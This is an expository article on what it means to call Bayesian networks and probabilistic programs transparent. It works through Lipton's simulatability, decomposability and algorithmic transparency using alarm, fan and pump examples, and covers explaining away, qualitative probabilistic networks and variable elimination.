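# Kinds of transparency in Bayesian networks and probabilistic programs

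## Bayesian networks, probabilistic programs and three meanings of transparency

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities and how they depend on one another, together with the numbers needed to calculate with it. A probabilistic program expresses the same kind of model in computer code. People use both to infer things they cannot observe from things they can, such as a disease from its symptoms or an object's position from sensor readings. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the theory of Bayesian networks in a 1988 book. *bnRep* (Leonelli, 2024) lists fields that now use them, including engineering reliability, environmental science, health care and supply chains.

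Someone who knows the subject can usually read a Bayesian network's diagram, and someone who can program can usually read a probabilistic program's code, so researchers often describe these models as transparent. They usually contrast them with neural networks, which store what they have learned in many numerical weights that mean little to a person individually. But "transparent" has more than one meaning, and a model can be transparent in one sense without being transparent in the others. For example, a doctor might agree with every arrow and number in a diagnostic network and still be unable to guess what probability it will give for a particular patient.

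### A network with three nodes

Suppose a machine has an alarm, and either a fault in the machine or a surge in the power supply can trigger it. A Bayesian network for this situation has a node for each of three true-or-false variables: Fault, Surge and Alarm. One arrow runs from Fault to Alarm and another from Surge to Alarm.

```
Fault  --->  Alarm  <---  Surge
```

An arrow from one variable to another means that the probability of the second depends directly on the value of the first. Fault and Surge are the *parents* of Alarm, and neither has parents of its own. The arrows must never form a loop. No arrow joins Fault and Surge, so whoever drew this graph assumed that, before anything is observed, a surge makes a fault neither more nor less likely. If surges damage the machine, the graph is wrong, however easy it is to read. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Box's maxim for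 such cases, that all models are wrong but some are useful.

A graph alone does not specify the local probabilities, as Stanford CS221's *Bayesian networks*, a course module with a very similar three-node alarm, points out. Each node therefore comes with a *conditional probability table*, which gives the node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Fault and Surge each need a single number, the probability that the node is true. Alarm needs four: the probability that it rings with neither cause present, with only a fault, with only a surge, and with both.

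Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of one complete state of affairs:

P(Fault, Surge, Alarm) = P(Fault) × P(Surge) × P(Alarm | Fault, Surge)

The upright bar means "given". The probabilities of all eight possible states make up the *joint distribution*, and the equation is its *factorization*, a way of building a large table out of small ones. For a network with variables X₁ to Xₙ the general rule has one factor per node:

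P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

With three variables, the tables take six numbers, only one fewer than the full joint distribution (its eighth number follows from the other seven, since all eight add up to one). The difference grows quickly as variables are added. *Probabilistic Programming* (Gordon, Henzinger and colleagues, 2014) uses a network about a student, with five two-valued variables: the difficulty of a course, the student's intelligence, the grade, the score in a standard admissions test, and the strength of the professor's letter of recommendation. The full joint distribution would take 31 numbers, and the tables need ten. To find the probability of one complete combination of values, a person looks up five entries and multiplies them. For the paper's example, this gives 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.00576.

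People rarely want the probability of a complete combination. They usually know some of the values and want the probability of another. For example, an operator who hears the alarm wants to know how likely a fault is. The ringing alarm is a *finding*, an observed value that the operator enters into the model. The probability of a fault given this finding is a *posterior*, and calculating posteriors from a model and its findings is called *inference*. None of the three tables contains the posterior for Fault, and whoever built the network may never have thought about it. To get it, a person or a computer has to combine entries from all the tables, accounting for both the possibility that a surge happened and the possibility that it didn't.

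### The same model as code

A probabilistic program describes how data could have come about through random choices. For the alarm it needs only a few lines:

```
fault = random_true(p_fault)
surge = random_true(p_surge)
alarm = random_true(p_alarm[fault, surge])
observe(alarm is true)
return fault
```

Here `random_true(p)` returns true with probability p. The first three lines correspond to the three tables, with parents before children, and running them once produces one imaginary history of the machine. The Stanford CS221 module defines the probability of a combination of values as the probability that the program generates it. The fourth line enters the finding, and the fifth names the variable whose posterior the user wants.

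The `observe` line is the part unfamiliar to an ordinary programmer. Gordon and colleagues explain it with two fair coins. Without an observation, the four outcomes each have a probability of one quarter. A line observing that at least one coin came up heads blocks every run in which both came up tails. The three remaining outcomes then have a probability of one third each, so the probability that the first coin shows heads rises from one half to two thirds. No line of the program contains this last number, just as no table in the alarm network contains the posterior for a fault.

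Gordon and colleagues show that any Bayesian network can become a loop-free program in this way. Programs can also include loops that run a different number of times on each execution, so the number of random choices is uncertain, which a fixed diagram cannot represent. Van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018) devote half of *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* to these more general languages, in which software has to do inference by running the program repeatedly.

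People who write probabilistic programs normally leave inference to software that someone else wrote. Gordon and colleagues want to "hide the details of inference" in the compiler and runtime so that programmers who know their own field, but perhaps little probability theory, can build models. A probabilistic program therefore shows its assumptions but deliberately hides the calculation, so whether we call it transparent depends on which of these we mean.

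### Lipton's three notions

The most widely used vocabulary for transparency comes from machine learning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and proposed more specific definitions. Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from *post-hoc explanation*, which is a separate account of an output, given after the model has produced it. Lipton then divided transparency into three kinds, one for the whole model, one for its parts and one for the algorithm.

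*Simulatability* is a property of the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton noted that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation that one answer requires, because a large model may need little computation to produce an answer. Lipton's example was the decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction. A full tree of yes-or-no questions ten levels deep contains 1,023 questions, but anyone who uses it answers only ten of them, so it is easy to follow for a single case even though it is too big to take in at once.

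This distinction matters more for Bayesian networks than for decision trees because the two standards can diverge in the opposite direction. A network's graph and tables may fit on a page while the posterior for a single variable takes a long calculation that uses most of them. A person who can survey the entire model then meets the first standard but may be far from meeting the second.

Lipton conceded that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thought that, given the limits of human cognition, the disagreement could span only several orders of magnitude. A model's type alone therefore doesn't make it simulatable. A very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same must be true of Bayesian networks, so whether one is simulatable depends on how large it is, how densely the arrows connect it, and which posterior the person has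 to work out.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can grasp. Lipton's example is a decision tree node that corresponds to a plain description, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. At its best, a conditional probability table meets this standard in every row. In an early version of the paper by Gordon and colleagues, two of the four rows in the student network's grade table have the same label, an intelligent student on a difficult course. A reader can see without running any inference that one of them must belong to the missing case, a less able student on a difficult course, and the program for the same network confirms it. A reader could not spot a misplaced weight in a neural network this way.

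Two of Lipton's cautions also apply here. The first is that the inputs have to be understandable, which rules out models that work on anonymous or heavily processed variables. The second is that a parameter can look meaningful even though its meaning depends on what else is in the model. In a linear model, for example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can switch from positive to negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Similarly, in the alarm network, the probability that the alarm rings given a fault is a different quantity when Surge is also a parent than when the modeller has left Surge out, although both may be described in the same words.

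The last notion, *algorithmic transparency*, needs an adjustment. Lipton's paper applied it to the *learning* algorithm, which sets a model's parameters from data. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on new data, but they could give no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and said the paper would cover Bayesian methods in less depth than others might.

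A model that a person writes by hand may involve no learning algorithm. An engineer draws the three nodes and fills in six numbers. The only algorithm left is the one that performs inference, and we can ask the same sort of question about it that Lipton asked about training, namely whether it converges and whether the result is right. Here algorithmic transparency therefore means that people understand what the inference algorithm does and when it gives the right answer. This is still fairly close to Lipton's use of the term because, as van de Meent and colleagues point out, modellers can also use inference to learn a model's parameters or structure from data by treating them as further unknowns.

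Other writers have already moved the term "algorithmic transparency" in this direction. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, define it as the user's ability to understand how a model gets from input to output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) similarly requires that the mathematical process from input to output be open to scrutiny. It gives as one example naive Bayes, a simple Bayesian network in which one class variable is the parent of every observed feature. The other two notions have stayed closer to their original meanings. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) takes both from Lipton as design requirements, and describes simulatability as a biologist working through the computations for a single example step by step.

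### What people have claimed for Bayesian networks

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2011) make the often-repeated claim that a machine learner based on decision trees or Bayesian networks is "much more transparent ..." than a complicated neural network. They imagine a bank whose algorithm rejects black mortgage applicants although their race is not among its inputs. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is based on decision trees or Bayesian networks, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or used to live in poor areas.

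That is a fairly modest claim. The auditor finds out *which inputs* the algorithm relies on, which is decomposability. Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't discuss working out what the algorithm will decide for a given applicant, and a few paragraphs later they list predictability as a separate requirement, because transparency is "not the only desirable feature of AI". Luke Muehlhauser quoted the passage in 2013 in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. He replaced the detail about addresses with a bracketed paraphrase in which the auditor discovers why the algorithm made the judgments it did. This is a somewhat stronger claim, since knowing that an address counts for something is much less than knowing why one applicant's probability came out at 0.3 and another's at 0.6.

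Muehlhauser was more cautious than the quotation suggests. In a footnote, he grants the common view that Bayesian networks are more transparent than neural networks, but adds that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no intuitive human concept may be no more transparent than a large neural network. This example combines two separate difficulties. Hundreds of nodes threaten simulatability, while nodes without an intuitive meaning destroy decomposability, even in a network of five. He does not address the case in between, a network with hundreds of nodes that all have good names, which is roughly what the builders of large expert-made networks aim for.

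Muehlhauser also asked how transparency changes with scale. A logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but it is far from obvious which is more transparent at 100,000 of each, since one can at least query the network about a particular variable. A second question in the MIRI post is whether calling a system a "Bayesian network" reliably predicts its transparency, since a logic-based system can in principle express the same probabilistic model. Muehlhauser did not answer either question.

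People who build these networks write more confidently about their transparency. Leonelli's *bnRep* is a software package that collects more than 200 published Bayesian networks for reuse. In explaining the method's success, Leonelli contrasts it with black-box models and credits it with "an intuitive, transparent structure" that people can use without deep expertise in computer science or mathematics. That description fits a graph with sensibly named nodes quite well, but it doesn't cover how anyone gets from the structure to a posterior. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) similarly argues that a Bayesian network can be more explainable than deep learning, since the graph makes explicit which variables depend on which. Software learned that paper's graph from data, within restrictions the researchers had set to keep it close to the way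 environmental quality indices fit together. Lifting one of the restrictions improved the fit to the data, so some of the graph's readability depended on accepting a worse fit.

Daphne Koller, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on these models, said in an interview printed in full in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford 2018) that probabilistic models "lie on a continuum". At one end are models that try to encode the structure of a subject in a way that makes sense to people, and at the other are models that only capture the statistical properties of data. On that account, some Bayesian networks are near the interpretable end and others are not, depending on what their makers were trying to do. This differs somewhat from the report in *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán 2020), which cites the interview and says that Koller ascribed an intermediate degree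 of interpretability to these models. Van de Meent and colleagues observe that models range from scientific simulators with interpretable intermediate results to deliberately abstract ones, which suggests the same variation among probabilistic programs.

Naik and Turán's own assessment is more useful here because it separates the network from the calculation. They call a Bayesian network a clear representation of the dependencies among its variables, though they note that stating those dependencies exactly takes some care. They describe inference from findings as computationally involved and hard to interpret for users unfamiliar with probabilistic reasoning. In Lipton's terms, they accept that Bayesian networks are decomposable but doubt that they are simulatable for the ordinary user.

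### Whether one kind of transparency brings the others with it

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the three notions as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) repeats this scheme and includes Bayesian models among its examples of transparent models.

The survey's treatment of Bayesian models shows how the scheme works in practice. The text places them under all three headings and warns that overly complex or cumbersome variables can cost a model the first two properties. A table then lays out what each level amounts to:

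| Level | What Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say of Bayesian models at this level |
|---|---|
| Simulatability | The intended audience should directly understand the variables and the statistical relationships among them |
| Decomposability | The relationships involve so many variables that an analyst must break them down into marginals (distributions over a few variables at a time) |
| Algorithmic transparency | Even the broken-down relationships resist interpretation, and only mathematical tools can analyse the model |
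| Post-hoc explanation | Not needed |

The first row requires people to understand the variables and how they relate, which is close to what Lipton calls decomposability. It does not mention calculation, so a network can satisfy it even if nobody can calculate a posterior by hand. The rows below describe successive stages in which a growing model becomes harder to understand, and "algorithmic transparency" names what remains when a person can no longer interpret the relationships. None of these rows concerns whether an inference algorithm gives the right answer.

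The table's "not needed" entry for post-hoc explanation of Bayesian networks is also hard to reconcile with the literature. Naik and Turán note that researchers have long studied explanations for Bayesian networks. In their own proposal, the opaque model to be explained can be a neural network or a Bayesian network, and they discuss work that turns a Bayesian network's inference into arguments for and against a conclusion. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also mark logistic regression "not needed" in their table, but their text acknowledges that non-expert audiences may want post-hoc help with it. They insist throughout that explainability is relative to an audience, but their table has no column for audience.

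The nesting fails under Lipton's definitions. If we rename the alarm network's variables X, Y and Z and keep their meanings secret, a person with a pencil can still work out the posterior for X given Z. The model remains simulatable, but its parts no longer mean anything to that person. Simulatability does not imply algorithmic transparency either. Someone can follow an inference recipe line by line and get the number it yields without any idea why the recipe is correct or when it would go wrong.

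Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could reply that they mean something richer by simulatability, since they present it as an extra demand on a model that is already decomposable. On that reading the nesting holds, but only by definition. It would also do little to support the usual argument for Bayesian networks. The nesting implies that if a person can simulate a model, they can understand its parts. But the case for calling these networks transparent nearly always starts from the parts, with their named nodes and readable tables, and the scheme gives no grounds for inferring that a person who understands the parts can work out what they jointly imply.

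## What the graph and tables show, and what must be calculated

From a Bayesian network's graph alone, a reader can draw conclusions only about independence, that is, whether learning one thing could change the probability of another. Whether the probability rises or falls, and by how much, also depends on the tables, often on several at once. Researchers worked out most of this theory in conference papers of the late 1980s and the 1990s.

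### What a graph guarantees

Suppose we add two nodes to the alarm network. A fault can also produce smoke, and a ringing alarm can lead the operator to call an engineer.

```
Smoke  <---  Fault  --->  Alarm  <---  Surge
                            |
                            v
                          Call
```

Anyone who draws this graph accepts the *Markov condition*: each variable is independent of its non-descendants once we know the values of its parents. (A node's descendants are the nodes we can reach from it by following arrows.) Call's only parent is Alarm, so once we know whether the alarm rang, learning about the smoke, the fault or the surge doesn't change the probability of a call.

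In the review article *Bayesian Networks*, which uses a fire alarm network of nearly the same shape, Darwiche (2010) says that people who build networks by hand rarely think about independence. They think about causes, and draw an arrow from X to Y when they believe X directly causes Y. Exactly one joint distribution satisfies both the Markov condition and the numbers in the tables, so the completed graph and tables determine every posterior.

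The condition also has consequences for variables that are further apart, which we can find by looking at how arrows meet along a path. Fault → Alarm → Call is a chain. A fault makes a call more likely, but only through the alarm, so once we know whether the alarm went off, learning about the fault doesn't change the probability of a call. Smoke ← Fault → Alarm has a common cause in the middle. Seeing smoke makes an alarm more likely because smoke is evidence of a fault, but if we already know whether there is a fault, seeing smoke doesn't change the probability of an alarm.

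In a common effect, such as Fault → Alarm ← Surge, by contrast, Fault and Surge are independent as long as we have no evidence about Alarm. Once we know that the alarm rang, news about a surge can change the probability of a fault. Learning that the engineer was called can also make Fault and Surge dependent, even if we haven't been told about the alarm, because the call is evidence that it rang.

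Pearl's test of *d-separation* combines these cases for a graph of any size. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, define it by considering every path between two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. Given some findings, a path is active if it meets two requirements:

- every node where two arrowheads meet has a finding, or has a descendant with one;
- no other node along the path has a finding.

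Two nodes are d-separated if no path between them is active. For example, the only path between Smoke and Surge runs through Fault and Alarm, and with no findings it is blocked at Alarm. If the alarm rings, the path becomes active, so seeing smoke can change the probability of a surge. If an engineer then checks for a fault, the result blocks the path again.

If two variables are d-separated, they are independent whatever numbers the tables contain. The d-separation test also finds every independence that a graph can guarantee. As Geiger and colleagues explain, any independence the test misses fails for some choice of numbers, so finding it requires looking at the numbers. A computer can run the test in time proportional to the number of arrows. A person can run it on a small graph by tracing paths, so a small network is simulatable for this one kind of question.

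The same test identifies the tables that matter to a query. Geiger and colleagues treat each table as an extra parent of its node and check whether that parent is d-separated from the variable of interest. An operator who hears the alarm and wants the probability of a fault needs the tables for Fault, Surge and Alarm, but not those for Smoke and Call, whose numbers cannot affect the answer. An auditor can therefore set aside parts of a large network before doing any arithmetic.

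An active path between two variables allows them to be dependent but doesn't guarantee that they are. Meek (2013), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved that if the table entries are drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of an independence that the graph doesn't imply is zero. Meek thought that very weak dependences were the more interesting problem for people who learn networks from data. They are also a problem for people reading a graph, because strong and negligible dependences look the same in it.

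### One graph with two different tables

Suppose Fault and Surge in the three-node network each have a probability of 0.10. In the first version of the alarm's table, the alarm rings with probability 0.01 if neither cause is present, 0.90 if only one is present, and 0.99 if both are. In the second version, the probability with only one cause present is 0.05, and the other two entries stay the same.

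To condition on the alarm, we multiply the probability of each combination of causes by the probability that the alarm rings in that case.

| Causes present | Probability of this combination | × alarm entry, table one | × alarm entry, table two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |
| Fault only | 0.09 | 0.0810 | 0.0045 |
| Surge only | 0.09 | 0.0810 | 0.0045 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
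| Total | 1.00 | 0.1800 | 0.0270 |

The posterior probability of a fault is the sum of the two rows that include a fault, divided by the total. In table one this is (0.0810 + 0.0099) / 0.1800 = 0.505, so the alarm raises the probability of a fault from 0.10 to about one half. If the operator then learns that there was a surge, only the last two rows remain possible, and the posterior falls to 0.0099 / (0.0810 + 0.0099) = 0.109. The surge accounts for the alarm so well that the probability of a fault returns almost to 0.10. This drop is called *explaining away*.

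With table two, the alarm raises the probability of a fault to (0.0045 + 0.0099) / 0.0270 = 0.533, much as before. But learning of the surge now *raises* it again, to 0.0099 / (0.0045 + 0.0099) = 0.688. Either cause alone seldom sets off this alarm, so if we know one is present, the ringing is evidence that the other is too.

The graph is the same in both cases. In both, a fault makes the alarm more likely whether or not there is a surge, and a surge makes it more likely whether or not there is a fault. An operator could know this and still not know whether to raise or lower the probability of a fault. People often make mistakes with structures like this one even when they have the numbers.

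### The product test

A short derivation shows which feature of the table decides the direction. Write p(both), p(fault), p(surge) and p(neither) for the four alarm entries, where p(fault) means the entry for a fault alone. It is easiest to work with odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. After the alarm has rung:

odds of a fault if there was a surge = prior odds × p(both) / p(surge)

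odds of a fault if there was no surge = prior odds × p(fault) / p(neither)

The prior odds are the same in both lines because Fault and Surge are independent before the alarm rings. Before the operator knows about the surge, the probability of a fault is a weighted average of its values in these two situations, so it lies between them. Learning of a surge therefore lowers it exactly when the first line gives the smaller odds. Multiplying out the fractions gives

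p(both) × p(neither) < p(fault) × p(surge)

In table one the left side is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 and the right side is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the surge explains the fault away. In table two the right side is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the inequality reverses. If the two products are equal, learning of the surge doesn't change the probability of the fault.

*Explaining 'explaining away'* (Wellman and Henrion, 1993) calls this property of the table *product synergy*. Confirming one cause reduces belief in the other when the synergy is negative and increases it when the synergy is positive. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) states the test as an if-and-only-if theorem for true-or-false variables. Its example of positive synergy is a fire that needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. Someone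 who sees smoke and then learns that flammable material was present has more reason to believe there was an ignition source.

The same paper shows that a popular kind of table, the *noisy-OR*, always produces explaining away when the effect occurs. In a noisy-OR table, each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect. Table one is almost a noisy-OR (an exact one with the same other entries would have 0.9899 instead of 0.99). A reader who knows that the builder used a noisy-OR can predict the direction without multiplying anything, so this restriction on how people fill in the table makes the model easier to simulate.

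Even then, the reader knows only the direction of the effect. Suppose each cause alone sets off the alarm with probability 0.10, with everything else unchanged. The products are now 0.0099 and 0.01, so a surge still explains away a fault, but it lowers the probability of a fault only from 0.525 to 0.524, compared with a fall from 0.505 to 0.109 in table one. The new table is one of Meek's near misses, because replacing both 0.10 entries with about 0.0995 would make the two causes exactly independent once the alarm had rung.

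The direction can also depend on the finding. If the alarm in table two stays silent, the test has to use the probabilities of silence, which are 0.99 with neither cause, 0.95 with either alone and 0.01 with both. Learning of a surge then lowers the probability of a fault from 0.088 to 0.001, because the two together would almost certainly have set off the alarm. If the alarm rings, the same four entries lead to the opposite revision.

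*Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013) shows that when the evidence for the effect is indirect, the direction may also depend on how strongly that evidence suggests that the effect occurred. Suppose, using the table in which each cause alone gives 0.10, that the operator calls the engineer with probability 0.9 if the alarm rings and 0.1 if it doesn't. For someone who has heard the alarm, learning of a surge lowers the probability of a fault very slightly. But if they know only that the operator called, learning of a surge should raise it from 0.195 to 0.355.

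The main result in Druzdzel and Henrion concerns causes that nobody has observed. They describe an effect with three possible causes, A, B and X. The table below gives the probability of the effect:

| | A and B | One of A and B | Neither A nor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X present | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| X absent | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| X unknown, present with probability 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

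If X is present, the products are 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594 and 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. If X is absent, they are 0 and 0.04. In both cases the first product is smaller, so A and B explain each other away. When we don't know whether X is present, A and B instead make each other more likely, because averaging the two rows gives 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.297 against 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. These are products of averages, so the first can be larger even though it is smaller in each case separately. A person who inferred the answer from correct checks of both halves of the original table would therefore get it wrong. The paper also proves that noisy-OR tables don't have this problem.

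Darwiche's fire alarm example shows a different mismatch between a table and what it implies. The alarm rings with probability 0.99 if there is a fire and no tampering, 0.85 if there is tampering and no fire, 0.50 if there are both, and 0.0001 if there is neither. Fire therefore makes the alarm more likely to ring if nobody has tampered with it and less likely if someone has, so its effect has no single direction. Yet the two products in the product test are 0.00005 and 0.84, so fire and tampering explain each other away very strongly once the alarm has rung.

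### Opposed paths

Surprises can come from sources other than findings. Suppose a machine may get hot, a cooling fan usually switches on when it does, and the machine may fail.

```
Heat  --->  Fan  --->  Failure
  |                       ^
  +-----------------------+
```

The fan runs with probability 0.9 if the machine is hot and 0.1 if it is not. The table for Failure is:

| | Fan on | Fan off |
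|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Not hot | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Heat raises the probability of failure in both columns, from 0.02 to 0.10 with the fan on and from 0.20 to 0.50 with the fan off. Anyone looking at this table would probably conclude that hot machines fail more often.

To get the real answer, we have to average over what the fan is likely to be doing:

P(failure | hot) = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.14

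P(failure | not hot) = 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.182

Hot machines fail *less* often in general, because most of them have a fan running and most cool machines don't. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The reader who said yes understood each row of the table correctly, but mistook a comparison between machines with the same fan setting for a comparison between hot and cool machines in general.

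Heat raises the probability of failure directly and lowers it by making the fan more likely to come on. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers in both tables. If the fan came on in hot machines with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, the probability of failure given heat would be 0.22, and hot machines would fail more often than cool ones. The two effects cancel when the fan comes on in hot machines with probability of about 0.795, a number that appears nowhere in the network.

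### Networks with only plus and minus signs

People who explain a model often leave out the numbers and say only that one thing makes another more or less likely. The computer scientist Michael Wellman formalized this habit in *qualitative probabilistic networks*, which keep the graph of a Bayesian network but replace its tables with signs. He introduced them in his doctoral thesis, *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty* (1988), and a journal article, *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990), made them better known. They are a good test of how much a person can work out from a network's graph and a general sense of what its tables mean.

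For true-or-false variables, an arrow from A to B gets a plus sign if A never makes B less likely, whatever the values of B's other parents:

P(B | A, x) ≥ P(B | not A, x) for every combination x of the other parents

A minus sign reverses the inequality. If neither inequality holds in every context, the arrow gets a question mark, as both arrows into Darwiche's alarm would. For quantities with more than two values, such as temperature, a plus sign means that raising A shifts the whole distribution of B upwards, in the sense that the probability of B being at or below any given threshold never increases.

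Wellman argued that statements about the direction of an effect are often safer than numbers. In the thesis's example of digitalis, a heart drug, the exact probabilities differ from patient to patient, but the directions of the effects are fairly constant, so conclusions from the directions alone hold for many patients.

To combine signs along a path of arrows in the same direction, we multiply them, so a plus and a minus give a minus, and two minuses give a plus. Where several paths join the same two variables, we add the signs of the paths. Two pluses give a plus, but a plus and a minus give a question mark, because we don't know which effect is larger. *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, a 1993 paper by Druzdzel and Henrion, describes an algorithm that passes signs from node to node in this way. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network,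 while calculating with the numbers can take far longer.

This works well when no paths conflict. Henrion and Druzdzel describe a man named Harry who starts sneezing in an acquaintance's house. A cold or an allergy to cats could explain it. He then sees paw prints, which either a cat or a dog could have made, and hears a dog barking. The bark makes a dog more likely. The dog helps explain the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely, and so does an allergy. That makes a cold more likely as the explanation for the sneezing. Two of these steps are explaining away, and each contributes a minus sign, so the bark's overall effect on the cold is positive.

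Most people could follow that explanation, and it gives the correct direction of each change but not the size. With the paper's tables, the probability of a cold is 0.52 after the sneezing, drops to about 0.27 after the paw prints, and rises to 0.44 after the bark. Harry could not tell from the chain of signs that the bark undoes roughly two thirds of the drop. The paper notes that the purely qualitative method gives little guidance about magnitude.

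For the machine with the fan, the method gives no direction for the effect of heat on failure. The arrow from Heat to Fan has a plus sign and the arrow from Fan to Failure has a minus sign, so the path through the fan is negative. The direct arrow from Heat to Failure is positive. Adding the two gives a question mark, because the net effect could be positive or negative depending on the numbers. The digitalis model has the same structure. The drug lowers the heart rate, which helps the patients the model covers, but it also makes a dangerous disturbance of the heart rhythm more likely. Wellman's rules identify the trade-off in both examples but can't determine which effect is stronger.

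A question mark can also spread. *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Liu and Wellman, 2013) gives the example of a flu shot, which makes flu less likely but pain more likely. Both flu and pain reduce well-being, so the shot's effect on well-being gets a question mark. If well-being in turn influences a decision to see a doctor, the shot's effect on that decision gets one too. If taking the shot and well-being are both true-or-false, however, the full tables in the original network always determine the sign of the shot's effect on well-being. That information is lost when the numbers are replaced with signs.

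Liu and Wellman tried to recover such answers with as little arithmetic as possible. Their program used the numbers to remove one node at a time, and checked after each removal whether the signs now settled the direction. They tested it on randomly generated ten-node networks in which every arrow had a definite sign and the full calculation gave a definite direction, with 10,000 networks in each experiment. On average, the program had to remove between 70 and 86 percent of the nodes that a complete numerical solution would have removed. In these networks, finding the direction therefore took most of the work of finding the number, though networks that people design may be harder or easier.

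They also proved that resolving such conflicts is *NP-hard* in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method that always works. The proof adds two nodes to an arbitrary network so that the sign of the influence between them depends on whether a chosen probability is above or below some threshold. Repeating the test with different thresholds narrows the range in which the probability can lie. A fast general method for finding signs could therefore be used to approximate probabilities quickly too.

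To reason from an effect back to its cause, the standard algorithms for combining signs carry a sign backwards along an arrow unchanged. *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks* (Carter, 2022) showed that this is invalid when variables have more than two values. In one of its examples, X and Y can each be 1, 2 or 3, and raising X always shifts Y upwards. But moving from Y = 2 to Y = 3 increases the chance that X has its lowest value from 0.17 to 0.27.

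Carter traced the mistake to a 1990 article in which Wellman misread an earlier theorem, and to the description of the 1993 algorithm, which stated the false rule explicitly. In one published demonstration, about a space shuttle engine, a high reading from a temperature probe was supposed to make a high temperature more likely, which in turn made a tank leak more likely. Carter imagined a probe that is normally exact but occasionally breaks and shows a random value between 5 and 10. A reading of 4.5 must be right, but a reading of 9 leaves a small chance that the true temperature is below 4. The higher reading therefore doesn't shift the whole distribution of the true temperature upwards, and every plus and minus sign the algorithm derived from the reading has to become a question mark.

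For about three decades, people could read every sign in these networks and follow every step of the algorithm, and still reach invalid conclusions. In Lipton's terms, the networks were decomposable and fairly easy to simulate, but the field was wrong about when the algorithm gave the right answer. The rule does hold for true-or-false variables, which make up a large part of the applied examples. Carter suggests redefining other variables as true-or-false where a sensible threshold exists.

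## How hard exact inference is to follow as networks grow

The three-node alarm network has eight possible states, so a person can list them all and add up the probabilities of those that match the findings. Each additional true-or-false variable doubles the list, so a network with 20 variables has 1,048,576 rows, too many to work through by hand. Where possible, computers avoid listing every row by using shortcuts that depend on the shape of the graph. A person can use the same shortcuts on some graphs.

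### Variable elimination on a chain

A pump is either working or broken on each of 20 days. It works on day 1 with probability 0.8. If it works one day, it works the next with probability 0.9. If it is broken one day, it works the next with probability 0.2, because a mechanic sometimes fixes it overnight.

```
Day 1 ---> Day 2 ---> Day 3 ---> ... ---> Day 20
```

The full joint distribution has an entry for each of the pump's 1,048,576 possible histories. To find the probability that the pump is working on day 20, we would add the entries for the half that end with a working pump. Each of these entries is a product of 20 numbers, so calculating them all would take almost ten million multiplications.

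*Variable elimination* gets the same answer by removing one variable at a time. Day 1 affects the later days only through day 2, so we can average over it and then forget it:

P(works on day 2) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The same calculation for day 3 gives 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.732. After 19 of these steps we reach day 20, with a probability of 0.667. Someone with a calculator could finish in ten minutes. Elimination takes less work than the long sum because of the school rule that ab + ac = a(b + c). It adds the terms that share later factors before multiplying, so it doesn't repeat the same multiplication for each term.

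We can use the same method for findings. If we find the pump broken on day 20 and want to know whether it worked on day 1, we work backwards. The finding has probability 0.1 if the pump worked on day 19 and 0.8 if it didn't. One day further back, it has probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17 if the pump worked on day 18, and 0.66 if it didn't. By day 1 the two numbers are nearly equal, so the finding lowers the probability that the pump worked on day 1 only from 0.8 to 0.7995.

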